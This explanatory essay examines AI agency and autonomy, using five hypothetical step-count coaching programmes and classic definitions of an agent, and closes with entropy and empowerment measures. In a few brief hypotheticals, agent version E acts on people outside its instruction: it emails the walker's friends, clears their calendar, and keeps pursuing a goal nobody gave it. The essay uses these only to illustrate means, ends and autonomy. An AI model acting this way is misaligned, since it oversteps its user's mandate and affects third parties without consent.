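# How Agentic an AI System Is, and How Far It Chooses Its Own Interventions

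## What an agent, an intervention and a degree of agency are

In computer science, an agent is a system that pursues a goal over time by sensing its environment and acting on it. This simplifies a definition from Franklin and Graesser's *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?* (1996). A thermostat fits the definition, and so do AI assistants that book travel and schedule meetings for their users. But a thermostat follows a rule its maker set, while an assistant told to arrange a trip chooses the airline, the flight time and whom to contact. People call a system more "agentic" the more it decides for itself. This matters most when the system's actions affect people, because it is then choosing what to do to them.

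### Environment, action, policy and goal

The environment is everything outside the system's boundary that the system can sense or affect. A thermostat's environment is the room and anyone in it. Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, also count computers, other people and other agents as part of an AI agent's environment. An action is anything the system does that can change the environment, such as switching on the heating. A policy is the rule that maps what the system has observed to what it does next, such as turning on the heating when the room is below 20 degrees. An engineer can write the policy by hand, or the system can learn it, as a driver learns to slow down when the car ahead brakes. The goal is what the actions are for, such as a warm room for the thermostat or a safe arrival for the driver.

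*Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) contrasts an industrial program, the Kubernetes operator, with agents built on language models (programs trained on huge amounts of text). A Kubernetes operator watches a group of servers and corrects any departure from the state an engineer asked for. A developer writes its policy before it goes into service, and the policy stays as written. The agents built on language models take a goal in plain English and work out a course of action on the spot.

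Foster calls that "policy generation", but the phrase can mislead, because a system can produce a new plan every day without its policy changing. Foster also points out that a language model is a fixed function while it runs. The policy, in the sense used above, is that function together with any instructions its users have added, and Tuesday's plan is one of its outputs.

### Interventions and their form

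An intervention is an action taken to change the state of a person, a group or a system. For example, a teacher intervenes by moving a restless pupil to the front row. The goal is to get the pupil to pay attention. The form of the intervention is everything else about it: its kind (a new seat rather than a quiet word), its target (this pupil rather than a chatty neighbour), its timing, content and strength, and its place in the sequence of things the teacher tries.

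Researchers who build health programmes for phones call a programme that fits its support to a person's changing circumstances a just-in-time adaptive intervention. *Missing data in microrandomized trials* describes one for people giving up smoking. At each "decision point", every two hours of the waking day, the programme checks a "tailoring variable", here the participant's reported stress level. It then selects one of three "intervention options": a prompt to try an easy self-control strategy, a prompt to try a more demanding one, or no prompt. A "decision rule" made of if-then statements connects the stress level to the option. This rule is a written policy. Because sending no prompt is one of the options, not intervening is also a choice under the policy.

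*Beyond the current state of just-in-time adaptive interventions in mental health* says developers must decide when to intervene, when to abstain, which intervention to give to whom, and in what setting. In most programmes, people make these decisions before launch. Kim, Mansour-Assi and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing and Testing an Individualized and Adaptive Physical Activity Digital Health Intervention*, write that current digital health programmes rely mostly on rules fixed in advance.

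The smoking programme also has a long-term goal and a short-term goal. The long-term goal is for the participant to go seven days in a row without a cigarette by week 12. The short-term goal is for the participant to have used a self-control strategy in the past hour, which the developers expect to help with the long-term goal. The short-term goal is easier to use for guiding the programme because the result is known within the hour. A system's measured goal is the quantity its designers set it to raise, which may differ from what they want.

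### Five versions of a walking programme

Suppose a health service wants a person to walk more and sets a sensible target of 7,000 steps a day. *Daily steps and health outcomes in adults* (2025), a review, pooled 14 studies of mortality and found that walking 7,000 steps a day was associated with a 47% lower risk of death than walking 2,000. Some of this difference may arise because people who are already healthier walk more. The service could build a phone programme to encourage this in any of five ways.

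| Version | What it does | What the system settles |
|---|---|---|
| A | Sends the same reminder at six every evening | Nothing |
| B | Sends a reminder when the step count is low at noon | Whether today brings a reminder, by a threshold the designer wrote |
| C | Learns which of four messages works | Which of the four to send |
| D | Schedules messages over a week with a fixed model of their effects | Which message goes out when, and in what order |
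| E | Acts as a language-model agent with calendar, email and phone tools, and with one instruction: get the person to 7,000 steps a day | Nearly everything: kind, target, timing, content, strength and order |

Every system in the table has the same goal, but further down the table, the system decides more of the intervention's form and the designer decides less. The designer of A could print out next year's messages today. The designer of B cannot predict which days will bring a reminder, but knows exactly what the reminder will be and what will trigger it. The designer of E cannot list the possible interventions. E might turn a sit-down meeting into a walking one, email a friend to suggest a stroll, or call a sports centre about a hiking group. The email and the call act on people other than the one who is supposed to walk, and the instruction does not mention these people.

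All five closely resemble systems that are in use or being tested. Kim and colleagues' trial, YourMove, enrolled 386 inactive adults for a year each. Its comparison group resembles A, because everyone in it gets a goal of 10,000 steps every day and 150 points for meeting it. *Exploring the Acceptance of Just-in-Time Adaptive Lifestyle Support* describes a system similar to B for people with type 2 diabetes, in which if-then rules select the messages that suit a participant's latest answers. If several messages suit, the system picks one at random. Nobody decided in advance which of those messages the participant would get, but the system did not choose it to fit the situation either.

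An example of C is a month-long experiment reported in *Tailored Behavior-Change Messaging for Physical Activity* (Song, Hofer and colleagues, 2025). One arm of the experiment used a contextual bandit, an algorithm that learns by trial which of a few options works best in which circumstances. Each day the bandit took in the participant's state, such as how confident they felt about exercising. It then estimated how well each of four message types would do, drawing each estimate at random from a probability distribution based on earlier results, and sent the type with the highest estimate. Afterward it recorded the result and updated the distribution. Because the estimates are random draws, the algorithm still occasionally sends a type with poor or few past results, so it can correct an estimate that was too low.

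The same experiment shows that researchers can hand over decisions about the form of an intervention in parts. In another arm, a language model, GPT-4 Turbo, picked one of the same four message types, which the researchers had set, and then wrote the message itself. In a third arm, the bandit picked the type and the language model only wrote the message. Participants found the language model's messages more acceptable than the stock ones, however the type was picked. The evidence that participants' motivation changed over the month was weak, and only 54 of the 93 people who enrolled took an active part.

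YourMove's other group gets something close to D. The programme first experiments on each participant to build a mathematical model of how that person responds to goals and rewards. A controller then uses the model to predict the effects of different step goals and point rewards, and sets both each day. *Data-Driven Mobile Health* (2025) reports simulations, based on one walker's data, of such a controller aiming for "ambitious but doable" goals. YourMove goes beyond D, whose model never changes, in one respect, which is that the controller's later decisions take into account the gap between prediction and result.

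The components of E are already available in commercial products. CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* (September 2026) reports that dots schedule meetings, make travel arrangements and take on delegated work. CBS News' *Anthropic debuts Claude Duet personal AI agent* (October 2026) describes a rival that Anthropic has opened to a waiting list of subscribers. Bell's *Meta's Muse can now make calls on your behalf* (2026) reports that Meta's agent, Muse, can also telephone businesses to make appointments and reservations for paying users. These are general assistants rather than walking coaches, but a user could already give one of them E's instruction.

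### Means and ends

An agent can choose means, which are ways to reach a goal somebody has already set, or ends, which are the goals themselves. A taxi driver chooses only the means when picking a route to the passenger's chosen destination. Miehling and colleagues make the same distinction for AI. The kind of agency they define involves autonomy in means only, and they treat a system that generates its own goals as meeting a stronger condition.

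The five walking programmes differ in their means. The health service sets the end even for E, despite E's freedom. If E concluded that the person needed sleep more than exercise and began clearing their calendar for early nights, it would be changing that end.

The line is harder to draw when a system sets itself goals along the way. *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (2024) reserves the word "agent" for systems that do this, and gives the example of a capuchin monkey, which starts out wanting food and learns from other monkeys to crack things open with a stone. E might likewise set itself the goal of finding the person a walking partner. One way to tell whether this goal is a means or an end is to see whether E drops it when it stops being useful. If the person starts walking 7,000 steps a day alone and E still emails possible partners, it is now pursuing an end that nobody gave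 it.

Vague instructions also blur the line. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (2023) uses "underspecification" for the degree to which a system can reach a goal set by its operators without being told how. E's instruction specifies the goal but not how to reach it. An instruction to "make her healthier" would leave part of the goal open too, because E would have to decide whether health meant steps, sleep or weight.

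### Agency and autonomy

Agency is a system's capacity to steer outcomes toward a goal (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, 2025). Autonomy is how much people let the system do without their approval. A system can be high in one and low in the other, although people use the words interchangeably in everyday speech. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes a hypothetical agent that runs all day in the background, unchecked, with a calculator as its only tool. It has high autonomy and little agency. An agent that has many tools but keeps stopping to consult its user has more agency and less autonomy.

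Version A is like the calculator. It can run for years unsupervised, but it can only send one sentence at six o'clock. If E had an approval button, no email or call would go out until the person tapped "yes", but E could still find and propose everything it could before. Removing the button would immediately increase E's autonomy without any change to the model or its tools. Feng and colleagues conclude that autonomy is a decision for developers rather than an automatic result of greater ability. They describe one agent at five levels of autonomy, keeping the model, tools and request the same. The user's role ranges from planning and calling on the agent for help at the lowest level to only observing at the highest.

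Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, treat the two as separate dimensions and illustrate combinations of high and low with examples from government offices. Their "supertool" can update official records or send formal notices, but only when an official triggers each step. Their "autonomous monitor" scans new legislation around the clock and posts briefings, but cannot alter any record. Safin and Balta measure agency by what a system can perceive and affect, and they count a new tool as adding agency only if it lets the system accomplish more in the task at hand. A phone line gives E more agency if some walking groups take bookings only by voice, while a second email account probably adds none.

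*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) instead treats autonomy as one of four components of agency, alongside efficacy, goal complexity and generality. Under that definition, E becomes less of an agent when someone adds the approval button. This is a reasonable way to describe a product as people use it, but it is awkward for judging what a system could do, because the answer would depend on a setting that any administrator can switch. Separating agency from autonomy also matters for testing. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) finds that most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks, which are standard tests of how well a system performs tasks. These tests don't measure how often the system will stop and ask.

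### Degrees of agency

Researchers who treat agency as a matter of degree break it up in overlapping ways. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* names underspecification, directness of impact, goal-directedness and long-term planning. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) names goal-directedness, intelligence and "affordances", meaning the range of actions open to a system. Miehling and colleagues ask how a system generates actions, whether it represents what its actions lead to, and whether it adapts when those relationships change. Their three conditions correspond closely to three dimensions on which one can place any agent:

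- Flexible action choice is choosing among several possible actions according to the situation.
- Planning is choosing present actions by predicting where sequences of actions would lead.
- Policy updating is changing the policy in the light of experience, or of news about how the world works.

The list does not include tools or permissions. A tool adds to the actions a system could take, which allows more room for flexible choice, but a program with a hundred tools and one fixed routine is no more flexible than A.

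The dimensions do not form a single scale. A 1991 taxonomy by Brustoloni, which Franklin and Graesser summarise, treats them as one: regulation agents only react, planning agents plan, and adaptive agents plan and also learn. C fits none of these types, because it learns from every message it sends but never looks past the next one. D looks a week ahead but learns nothing from how the week went.

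## Deciding whether a program is an agent

The three dimensions apply only to agents, so the first step is to decide whether a program is one. The answer often depends on which parts of the software are included. Version E of the walking programme contains a language model, which on its own turns text into more text. It also has calendar, email and phone tools, a file of notes about the walker, and some short, ordinary code that keeps calling the model until the job is finished. A company's servers, the filters that screen outgoing messages, and the staff who answer complaints support all of this.

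### Fixing the boundary

One could draw E's boundary around the model alone, the model with its tools and memory, or the whole service. If only the model is inside, the calendar and the notes belong to the environment, and producing text is the only action. If the tools are also inside, the actions include emailing a friend and phoning a sports centre. If the whole service is inside, the actions include whatever the staff decide to do, and the system is no longer just a program.

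*Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) traces mistaken beliefs about these systems to people blurring such lines, for example between a model and its external memory. E's notes file stores the walker's dislike of treadmills, though someone might say that E's model remembers it. If someone deleted the file, the model would suggest a treadmill the next day.

A program and its parts can all be agents. Franklin and Graesser describe Sumpy, a program that looks after the files on a computer. One part of it wanders through the directories, another compresses files, another makes backups, and another puts Sumpy to sleep when the machine is busy. Each part senses and acts for itself and has its own small job, so they count each part as an agent, as well as Sumpy as a whole. If one layer of a program does all the sensing and another does all the acting, neither layer is likely to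 be an agent on its own.

The system's boundary should depend on the question. Someone asking what E might do to the walker's friends should draw the boundary around the model with its tools and memory, because that is the smallest system that can send the friends an email. A regulator asking who is responsible for the email would draw it around the whole service.

### Franklin and Graesser's conditions

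Franklin and Graesser wanted a definition that would separate agents from ordinary programs, and they expected it to fail at the edges. It has six conditions, which one can check in turn:

- The system is situated in an environment and is part of it.
- It senses that environment.
- It acts on that environment.
- It does so over time, rather than once.
- It pursues its own agenda.
- Its actions affect what it senses later.

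Franklin and Graesser's phrase "its own agenda" includes goals that somebody else designed into the system, so keeping a room warm counts as a thermostat's agenda. They do require the system to work without needing anyone else to supply its input or interpret its output.

Franklin and Graesser's main example of a program that is not an agent is a payroll program. One could loosely say that it senses the world when it reads in the hours people worked, and acts on the world when it issues their pay. But what it pays out one month does not normally affect what it reads the next. It also runs once and then "goes into a coma", as they put it, until someone calls it again.

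A spell checker that runs when the writer asks for it fails for the same reasons. One that corrects errors as the writer types "might well be an agent", in Franklin and Graesser's words. It keeps reading a page that its own corrections have changed, and the writer may respond by changing a word back.

Thermostats and bacteria both count as agents under Franklin and Graesser's definition. A thermostat has one or two senses and a single action, but switching on the heating warms the room, which changes the temperature it senses next. Franklin and Graesser accept both results, but concede that this class of agents is too large to be of much use until one adds further properties, such as learning or mobility.

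A system can also be an agent in one environment and not in another. Franklin and Graesser give the example of a robot with only visual sensors, which stops being an agent in the dark.

### Two walking programmes and a chatbot

Version A of the walking programme sends the same reminder at six every evening. It acts, runs for months and has a goal set by its designer, but it is not an agent because it senses only the time, which its reminders cannot change. Franklin and Graesser raise a similar case against an IBM definition that required "some degree of independence". They ask whether a payroll program would qualify if it started itself on a certain day of the month. Under their own conditions, starting on schedule is not enough.

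Version B sends a reminder when the step count is low at noon. It clearly senses, acts, runs over time and has a goal, but it is less obvious that its reminders affect what it senses later. B checks the count only at noon, and the count resets at midnight, so if Monday's reminder leads to a walk that afternoon, B never detects the walk. The reminder affects B's later readings only if it also changes the following mornings, perhaps because the person starts walking to work. A reminder can plausibly do that, so B narrowly passes. A second check at three o'clock would remove the doubt. But if the person leaves the phone in a drawer, B reads zero every day and no reminder can change that, which puts B in the same position as the robot in the dark.

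Suppose the person asks a chatbot how to walk more and gets a list of tips. The model takes in the question, produces the list and stops. The list has no effect on what the model later takes in, so a single reply fails the test in the same way as the payroll program.

One complication is that a language model writes a word or part of a word at a time, and each piece becomes input for the next. This loop is internal if the boundary encloses the model for the whole reply. If the boundary encloses only one step, the model's output arguably affects what it senses later, but all it senses is its own unfinished sentence. Another complication is that in a long conversation, the user's next message depends on the model's last one. This is a borderline case because the chatbot still waits for someone to give it input, which Franklin and Graesser's agents do not need.

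The same model can be part of an agent if a programmer puts it in a loop with tools. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with about a line of code for each kind of system. The simplest program prints the model's output and ends. In a "multi-step agent", the program keeps carrying out steps as long as the model's output indicates that it should.

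In E, the code gives the model the instruction and a list of tools. The model writes a request, such as one for today's step count, and the code runs it and adds the result to the text the model reads next. If the model then writes a request to email a friend about a walk, the friend's reply will appear when the program later reads the inbox. E meets all six conditions, although its model may be identical to the chatbot's, so the agent is the model, loop and tools together.

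### Looser and tighter definitions

Franklin and Graesser compared ten earlier definitions of an agent before offering their own. One of the broadest, from a textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, covers whatever one can regard as using sensors to perceive its surroundings and effectors, such as hands or motors, to act on them. Franklin and Graesser object that this makes every program an agent, if receiving input counts as perceiving and producing output counts as acting. In their chapter *Intelligent Agents*, however, Russell and Norvig call the notion of an agent "a tool for analyzing systems" and deny that it divides the world into agents and everything else. Another textbook chapter, *Agents*, counts even the wind, gravity and a lamp as agents. It attributes preferences only to "purposive" agents, and treats whether something is purposive as a modelling assumption.

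Pattie Maes, a pioneer of agent research at MIT, used a stricter definition, in which agents are computational systems that act autonomously in a complex, changing environment to achieve a set of goals. This excludes people and animals, which are not computational systems in her sense, and probably the thermostat, because a room's temperature is too simple an environment. Franklin and Graesser could not tell whether it excludes the payroll program.

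Wooldridge and Jennings (1995), in *Intelligent agents*, distinguish a weak notion of agency from a stronger one. Under the weak notion, an agent works without direct intervention and has some control over its actions and internal state (autonomy), communicates with other agents or people (social ability), responds in good time to changes (reactivity), and takes the initiative in pursuit of goals (pro-activeness). The stronger notion adds that people describe or build the system in terms they usually apply to humans, such as belief, intention and obligation.

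The weak notion excludes the thermostat, which communicates with nobody and takes no initiative. B sends messages to a person, but only as a fixed reaction to a low count. The social requirement also excludes a robot vacuum cleaner that finds its way around a house and back to its charger without communicating with anyone. That seems a poor reason to deny that the robot is an agent, since it can still affect its surroundings, for example by knocking over a vase.

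Applying the wording of each definition to the same systems gives these verdicts:

| System | Franklin and Graesser | Russell and Norvig | Maes | Wooldridge and Jennings (weak notion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll program | No | Yes | Unclear | No |
| Thermostat | Yes | Yes | Probably not | No |
| Version A | No | Yes | Probably not | No |
| Version B | Yes, narrowly | Yes | Probably | No |
| Single chatbot reply | No | Yes | No | No |
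| Model in a loop with tools (version E) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Wooldridge and Jennings thought that disagreement over the word "agent" did little harm while people were building useful things, but they warned that it could become a "noise" term. Thirty years later, Bent (2025) argued in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* that the word had lost its usefulness. Bent points to two papers about "agents" from the same conference. One connects several language models to make medical decisions, and the other trains programs to play games such as hide-and-seek.

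Companies disagree as well. According to Bent, LangChain, a firm that makes tools for building agents, defines an agent by whether a language model decides the "control flow", the order in which the parts of a program run. Anthropic's definition requires models to direct their own processes and use of tools. A program that uses a model only to choose which of two messages to send fits LangChain's definition but probably not Anthropic's. Mitchell and colleagues would call it a "router". They found people using "agent" for everything from a system that answers one prompt to a customer-support system that works through many steps.

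Bent sees practical problems in this. Researchers build tests around whichever aspect of agents they have in mind, which makes the results hard to compare, and lawmakers may adopt incomplete or outdated definitions. Bent proposes three minimum requirements: a measurable and lasting effect on the environment, goal-directed behaviour that includes multi-step planning, and a record of the environment's state that persists between interactions. Simple chatbots don't meet these requirements, while language models with tools are an edge case because whether they qualify depends on how developers have connected the tools.

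A drawback of requiring planning, as Bent does, is that it would exclude Version C of the walking programme, which learns every day from its effect on a person but never plans. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) treats being "agentic" as a matter of degree instead of adding another definition, and notes that a thermostat is an agent in the traditional sense. A low threshold is also safer for judging interventions, because a program that fails a definition can still send people messages, and someone still needs to ask how it chooses them.

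### A stricter account

The definitions so far take the system as given, and those that require a goal take the goal as given too. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, in *Defining Agency* (2009), ask what makes it one system and what makes the goal its own. They set three conditions for agency. Individuality means that the system distinguishes itself from its surroundings, without an observer having to do so. Interactional asymmetry means that the system is an active source of its interaction with its surroundings. Normativity means that the system regulates this activity by norms that arise from within it.

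Cases that fail one of the three conditions show what each condition adds. Gas in a container lacks individuality, because only the container holds it together. A kitten being warmed by its mother is an individual and benefits from the warmth, but the mother is the one acting. A person with Parkinson's disease is the source of a tremor, but the tremor serves no norm of theirs. A bacterium swimming towards food meets all three conditions. Its metabolism builds the membrane that separates it from the water, it drives its own movement, and it will die if it does not find enough food.

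Asymmetry is the hardest of the three to define, because physical influence always runs both ways. Barandiaran and colleagues reject energy as the test, since a gliding bird spends very little of its own. They also doubt that statistical measures of influence would work, because a person diving off a cliff and a person falling off one move in almost the same way. Their solution starts from two equations, given here in slightly simplified notation:

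dS/dt = F(S, E, Q)

dE/dt = G(S, E, Q)

S is the state of the system, E is the state of the environment, and Q is the set of conditions under which they interact. The equations say that each state changes in a way that depends on both, which is equally true of agents and rocks. An agent adds a third relation, which holds only at certain times:

Δp = H(S)

Here p is some of the conditions in Q, and Δp is a change in them that depends on the system's own state. The diver's muscles change the conditions from standing on rock to falling freely. Gravity then causes most of the motion, but the dive was still an action.

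Barandiaran and colleagues argue that a system must draw its own boundary. If a system counts as an individual only because an observer treats it as one, the observer must also be an individual, and if that takes a second observer, the explanation never ends. A thermostat fails on this account because people decide where the device ends and what temperature is right. Life is enough for agency but not strictly necessary, since other self-sustaining processes, such as habits, could also qualify, so the account does not rule out software in principle. A program that had to earn the money for its own servers, and changed its behaviour when the balance ran low, would come closer to being an agent than any version of the walking programme.

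Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, apply the three conditions to language models and conclude that the models are not autonomous agents. They find no individuality, because people build and maintain the model and it is unclear whether "the system" is the text, the network or the hardware. They find no normativity, because people set the error measure that training reduces, and nothing is at stake for the model if it does badly. They reach a mixed verdict on asymmetry, because a bare model only responds to prompts, but memory, tools and a loop let it change the conditions under which its next steps take place.

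One piece of their evidence, that models do not recognise a mistake unless someone prompts them to, is out of date, because current reasoning models often catch and correct errors before they answer. This does not affect the main argument, which is about where the standard of correctness comes from.

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that moral responsibility requires an agent that owns its actions as commitments, and that drawing the next word at random from a distribution is not a choice of that kind. *Position* (2025) claims more broadly that agents built on language models struggle to meet any criteria of agency. That claim is too strong for Franklin and Graesser's conditions, which E meets easily, but it is more plausible for accounts that require a stable identity.

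The functional reply is that a system's agency depends on what it does, not on what it is made of or where its goals came from. Miehling and colleagues take this view but acknowledge that AI researchers' conditions for agency are much looser than the ones people apply to humans. Barandiaran and Almendros grant that a functionalist can comfortably call a language model an agent. If thinking is drawing inferences from information, then a system thinks when it concludes from a forecast that someone should take an umbrella, even if it has never been rained on. They object that this view is too liberal because not every output is an action. For example, a person blown towards a bicycle by the wind has not acted, as they would have by reaching for it.

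Whether E could deserve blame may well depend on whether its goals are its own. This dispute doesn't affect whether E will email the walker's friend, so the functional view is the one to use for judging interventions. Functional definitions also differ, and the causal test on which Miehling and colleagues base theirs does not count a thermostat as an agent.

### How far the verdict depends on the observer

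Abel and colleagues argue that no one can determine whether a system has agency by examining the system alone. They divide Barandiaran and colleagues' account of agency into four conditions and contend that each depends on a choice the observer makes. Together, these choices form a "reference frame".

One such choice is where to draw the boundary between the agent and its environment. Abel and colleagues borrow the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, which can count as part of the person or part of the world depending on what the person is doing. In a program that learns with a neural network, the boundary could enclose the whole network or only its last few layers, and the best policy for the "agent" can depend on which boundary is used.

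Another condition is that the system must be the source of its own actions. A bird flapping its wings seems to meet this condition, while a wall knocked down by a wrecking ball does not. But whether a causal model contains an agent depends on which variables the modeller includes. If a model of B includes only the step count and the reminder, B appears to be the source of the reminder. If the modeller adds the designer's choice of threshold, the designer begins to look like the source.

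Goals are even harder to identify. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees behaves as if 20 degrees were its goal, and one could say that a rock has the goal of rolling downhill. The same problem arises in research that tries to infer a system's reward function from its behaviour. A reward function that gives zero for every outcome is consistent with anything a system does, because every behaviour gets the same reward. To choose between possible goals, an observer needs a further principle, such as preferring the simplest.

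The last condition is adaptation. B behaves differently on active and inactive days, but its rule never changes. B is adaptive if any change in output counts as adaptation, but not if the rule itself must change.

Abel and colleagues argue on philosophical grounds that these choices are arbitrary, and leave a formal proof to later work. Their argument about boundaries is stronger for software than for living things. A bacterium builds its own membrane, which gives an observer a reason to draw the boundary there. Nothing in E gives a similar reason to include the notes file or leave it out.

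Even so, some verdicts on a program are better than others. Speed is also relative to a frame. A passenger walking down the aisle of a train moves slowly relative to the train and fast relative to the track, and once people say which they mean, they can measure the speed and agree. Agency similarly depends on where we draw the system's boundary. Some payroll programs keep running totals for the year and read them back each month. The program's output affects its later input if the totals are outside the boundary, but not if they are inside it. If the boundary encloses the whole payroll department, the system receives complaints about wrong payments and corrects them, so it probably is an agent. These verdicts differ because they are about different systems, and anyone can check each of them.

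*To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a more mathematical definition. Its tests for an agent depend on stated choices, including what counts as outside the system and how far ahead to look, and it compares systems only when those choices match. Testing E with its tools and a rival product without them would be an unfair basis for concluding that only E is an agent.

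Some frames are also more useful than others. Wooldridge and Jennings quote the computer scientist Yoav Shoham, who observed that one can coherently describe a light switch as a very cooperative agent that passes on current whenever it believes people want it. The description fits the facts but doesn't help, because everyone already has a simpler explanation of the switch. For a complicated system, talking about goals may be the only practical way to predict what it will do. The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed this kind of usefulness as the test, and Abel and colleagues regard it as one possible way to choose a frame. It does not settle every case, because usefulness depends on how much the observer already knows. An engineer may be able to predict a program's behavior from its code when its users cannot.

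The judge should therefore state the frame along with the verdict. For E, the judge could say that the system is the model, its loop, its tools and its notes, and that the walker and everyone E can contact are outside it. The variables are the messages E sends, the calendar entries it changes and the walker's step counts. E's goal is 7,000 steps a day, and a different action in response to a different reading counts as adaptation. Someone who disagrees with the verdict can then say which of these choices they would change.

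### Common mistakes

Programs that do the same task can differ in whether they are agents, though people often judge a program by its task. Franklin and Graesser's two spell checkers do the same job, but only the one that works as the writer types is likely to be an agent. Similarly, a script can arrange a meeting in a single run by picking the first slot that is free in two calendars, even though the task sounds like a job for an agent.

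Product labels are no more reliable. Franklin and Graesser note that "agent" has two common meanings: one who acts, and one who acts in someone else's place with permission. A travel company might use the word in the second sense for a chat window that looks up a fare and stops. To tell whether the product is an agent, a buyer would have to find out what it senses after it acts, and whether it then does anything more without being asked.

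Fluent conversation can mislead in the same way. *Position* warns that people come to trust language-model systems too much because it is so easy to interact with them as if they were ordinary agents.

Observed behavior alone is also not enough to judge whether a system is an agent. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) illustrates this with poker, where the best player at the table can still lose through bad luck. If an email outage kept E from contacting anyone for a week, its record for that week would look much like that of a program that cannot send email, so the judge needs to know what E would have done with a working connection.

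Finally, whether a program is an agent does not determine how much it matters to people. A thermostat is an agent and a payroll program is not, but a fault in the payroll program could leave thousands unpaid.

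## Measuring how flexibly a system chooses its actions

Version C of the walking programme has four messages available, but that alone does not show how flexibly it chooses. It might send the same message every day, pick one at random, or fit the message to the walker's circumstances. An assessment of C therefore needs to distinguish how many actions it has available, how much its behaviour varies, and how well its actions fit the situation. A system chooses flexibly when it fits its actions to the situation, which requires more than one available action.

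### Counting the options

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, who study agency in terms of cause and effect, write that an agent must be able to choose among a set of options. They follow Dennett in calling this "degrees of freedom". A thermostat can choose only the heater's output, while most people can choose among a wide range of physical and verbal actions. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, pursues its goal more coherently than people do but has far fewer degrees of freedom.

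They treat influence as a separate dimension. A language model has the same options whether it talks only to its developers or to millions of users, but it has much more influence with the larger audience.

The count also depends on what one treats as a single option. This is easy to decide for C. For version E, "send an email" could count as one action, or as a separate action for every combination of recipient and text, which would be more than anyone could list. A sensible rule is to count two actions as different when the difference matters to somebody. An email inviting a friend on a walk is a different action from an email reminding the walker to go out, but two wordings of the same invitation are usually one action.

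### Variety and fit

Entropy is a measure of variety. If p(a) is the share of days on which a system takes action a, the entropy of its actions is:

H(A) = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a)

Entropy is measured in bits, and one bit is roughly one yes-or-no question. If C sends its four messages equally often, finding out today's message takes two such questions, so the entropy is 2 bits. If C sends the same message every day, the entropy is zero.

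Mutual information is a measure of fit:

I(S; A) = H(A) − H(A | S)

Here S is the situation, and H(A | S) is the entropy that remains, on average, once one knows the situation. Suppose that the walker is equally likely to be tired, busy, bored or stuck indoors, and that the designer wrote one message for each case. Five systems with these same four messages would score as follows:

| How the system chooses | Action entropy | Mutual information |
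|---|---|---|
| Sends the same message every day | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Picks a message at random | 2 bits | 0 bits |
| Sends the matching message 70% of the time, otherwise one of the other three at random | 2 bits | 0.64 bits |
| Always sends the matching message | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Always sends the tired walker the message for boredom, and mixes up the other three just as consistently | 2 bits | 2 bits |

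Knowing that the walker is tired doesn't help predict what the random system will send, so all of its entropy remains and its mutual information is zero. No entropy remains for the system that always sends the matching message. Four of the five systems would look equally varied to someone who saw only the messages sent.

The last row shows that mutual information measures consistency, not good judgement. A system that reliably sends the wrong message responds to the situation as closely as one that reliably sends the right message. Assessing whether the choices are good also requires checking their results.

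Mutual information also depends on which situations come up. Version B sends a reminder when the noon step count is low. If that happens on one day in four, the entropy of B's actions is 0.81 bits, and the mutual information is the same because the count determines what B does. If the person spends a month hiking and the count is never low, both figures fall to zero, even though B's rule hasn't changed.

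The randomness in C's algorithm raises H(A | S), the part of the entropy that the situation does not explain. An observer could easily mistake C's experiments with less successful messages for sensitivity to the walker's mood.

Liu and Gershman (2025), in *Action subsampling supports policy compression in large action spaces*, apply the same measure to people. They call it "policy complexity" and treat it as mentally demanding, since it takes effort to respond differently to every situation. They add that people facing many possible actions consider only some of them, and that someone who considers N actions can have a policy complexity of at most log₂ N bits. The same limit applies to software, so an agent with a hundred tools that only ever considers four actions cannot score above 2 bits.

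A low score is not necessarily a fault. If one message works best for this walker in every mood, the best policy is to send it every day, and that policy scores zero.

### Empowerment

Neither measure accounts for the effects of the actions. If the walker never looks at the phone, C could match its messages perfectly and change nothing. Empowerment measures how much difference a system's actions could make. *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) introduces the idea with the example of a corkscrew. Most people would rather own one than not, even when they have no bottle to open, because owning it keeps an option open.

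Formally, empowerment is the largest amount of information that a system's actions can carry into its later states:

Empowerment = max over p(a) of I(A; S′)

A is the action, S′ is the later state as the system senses it, and p(a) is a probability distribution over the available actions. To calculate empowerment, one finds the p(a) that maximizes the information S′ provides about A.

If each action has only one possible result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinct results. Four actions with four different results give log₂ 4, or 2 bits. If two of the four have the same result, only three results are possible, and empowerment is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. Adding a fifth action that duplicates an existing result doesn't change empowerment.

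The same calculation works for sequences of actions. Salge and colleagues describe an agent in a maze that can move in four directions or stay put. There are 25 possible sequences of two actions, but in open space they lead to only 13 squares, so the agent's empowerment is log₂ 13, or 3.7 bits. Its empowerment is lower near a wall.

People are less predictable than mazes. Suppose someone walks on 50% of the days with a reminder and 30% of the days without one. A health service would be very pleased with that effect, but the programme's empowerment over whether the person walks is only about 0.03 bits, because a walk is weak evidence that the programme sent a reminder. What the system senses also limits its empowerment. Lucas and Precup (2026), in *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity*, give log₂ of the number of states as the upper bound at each step. If a programme records only "walked"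 or "did not walk", its empowerment cannot exceed 1 bit, however many messages it can choose from.

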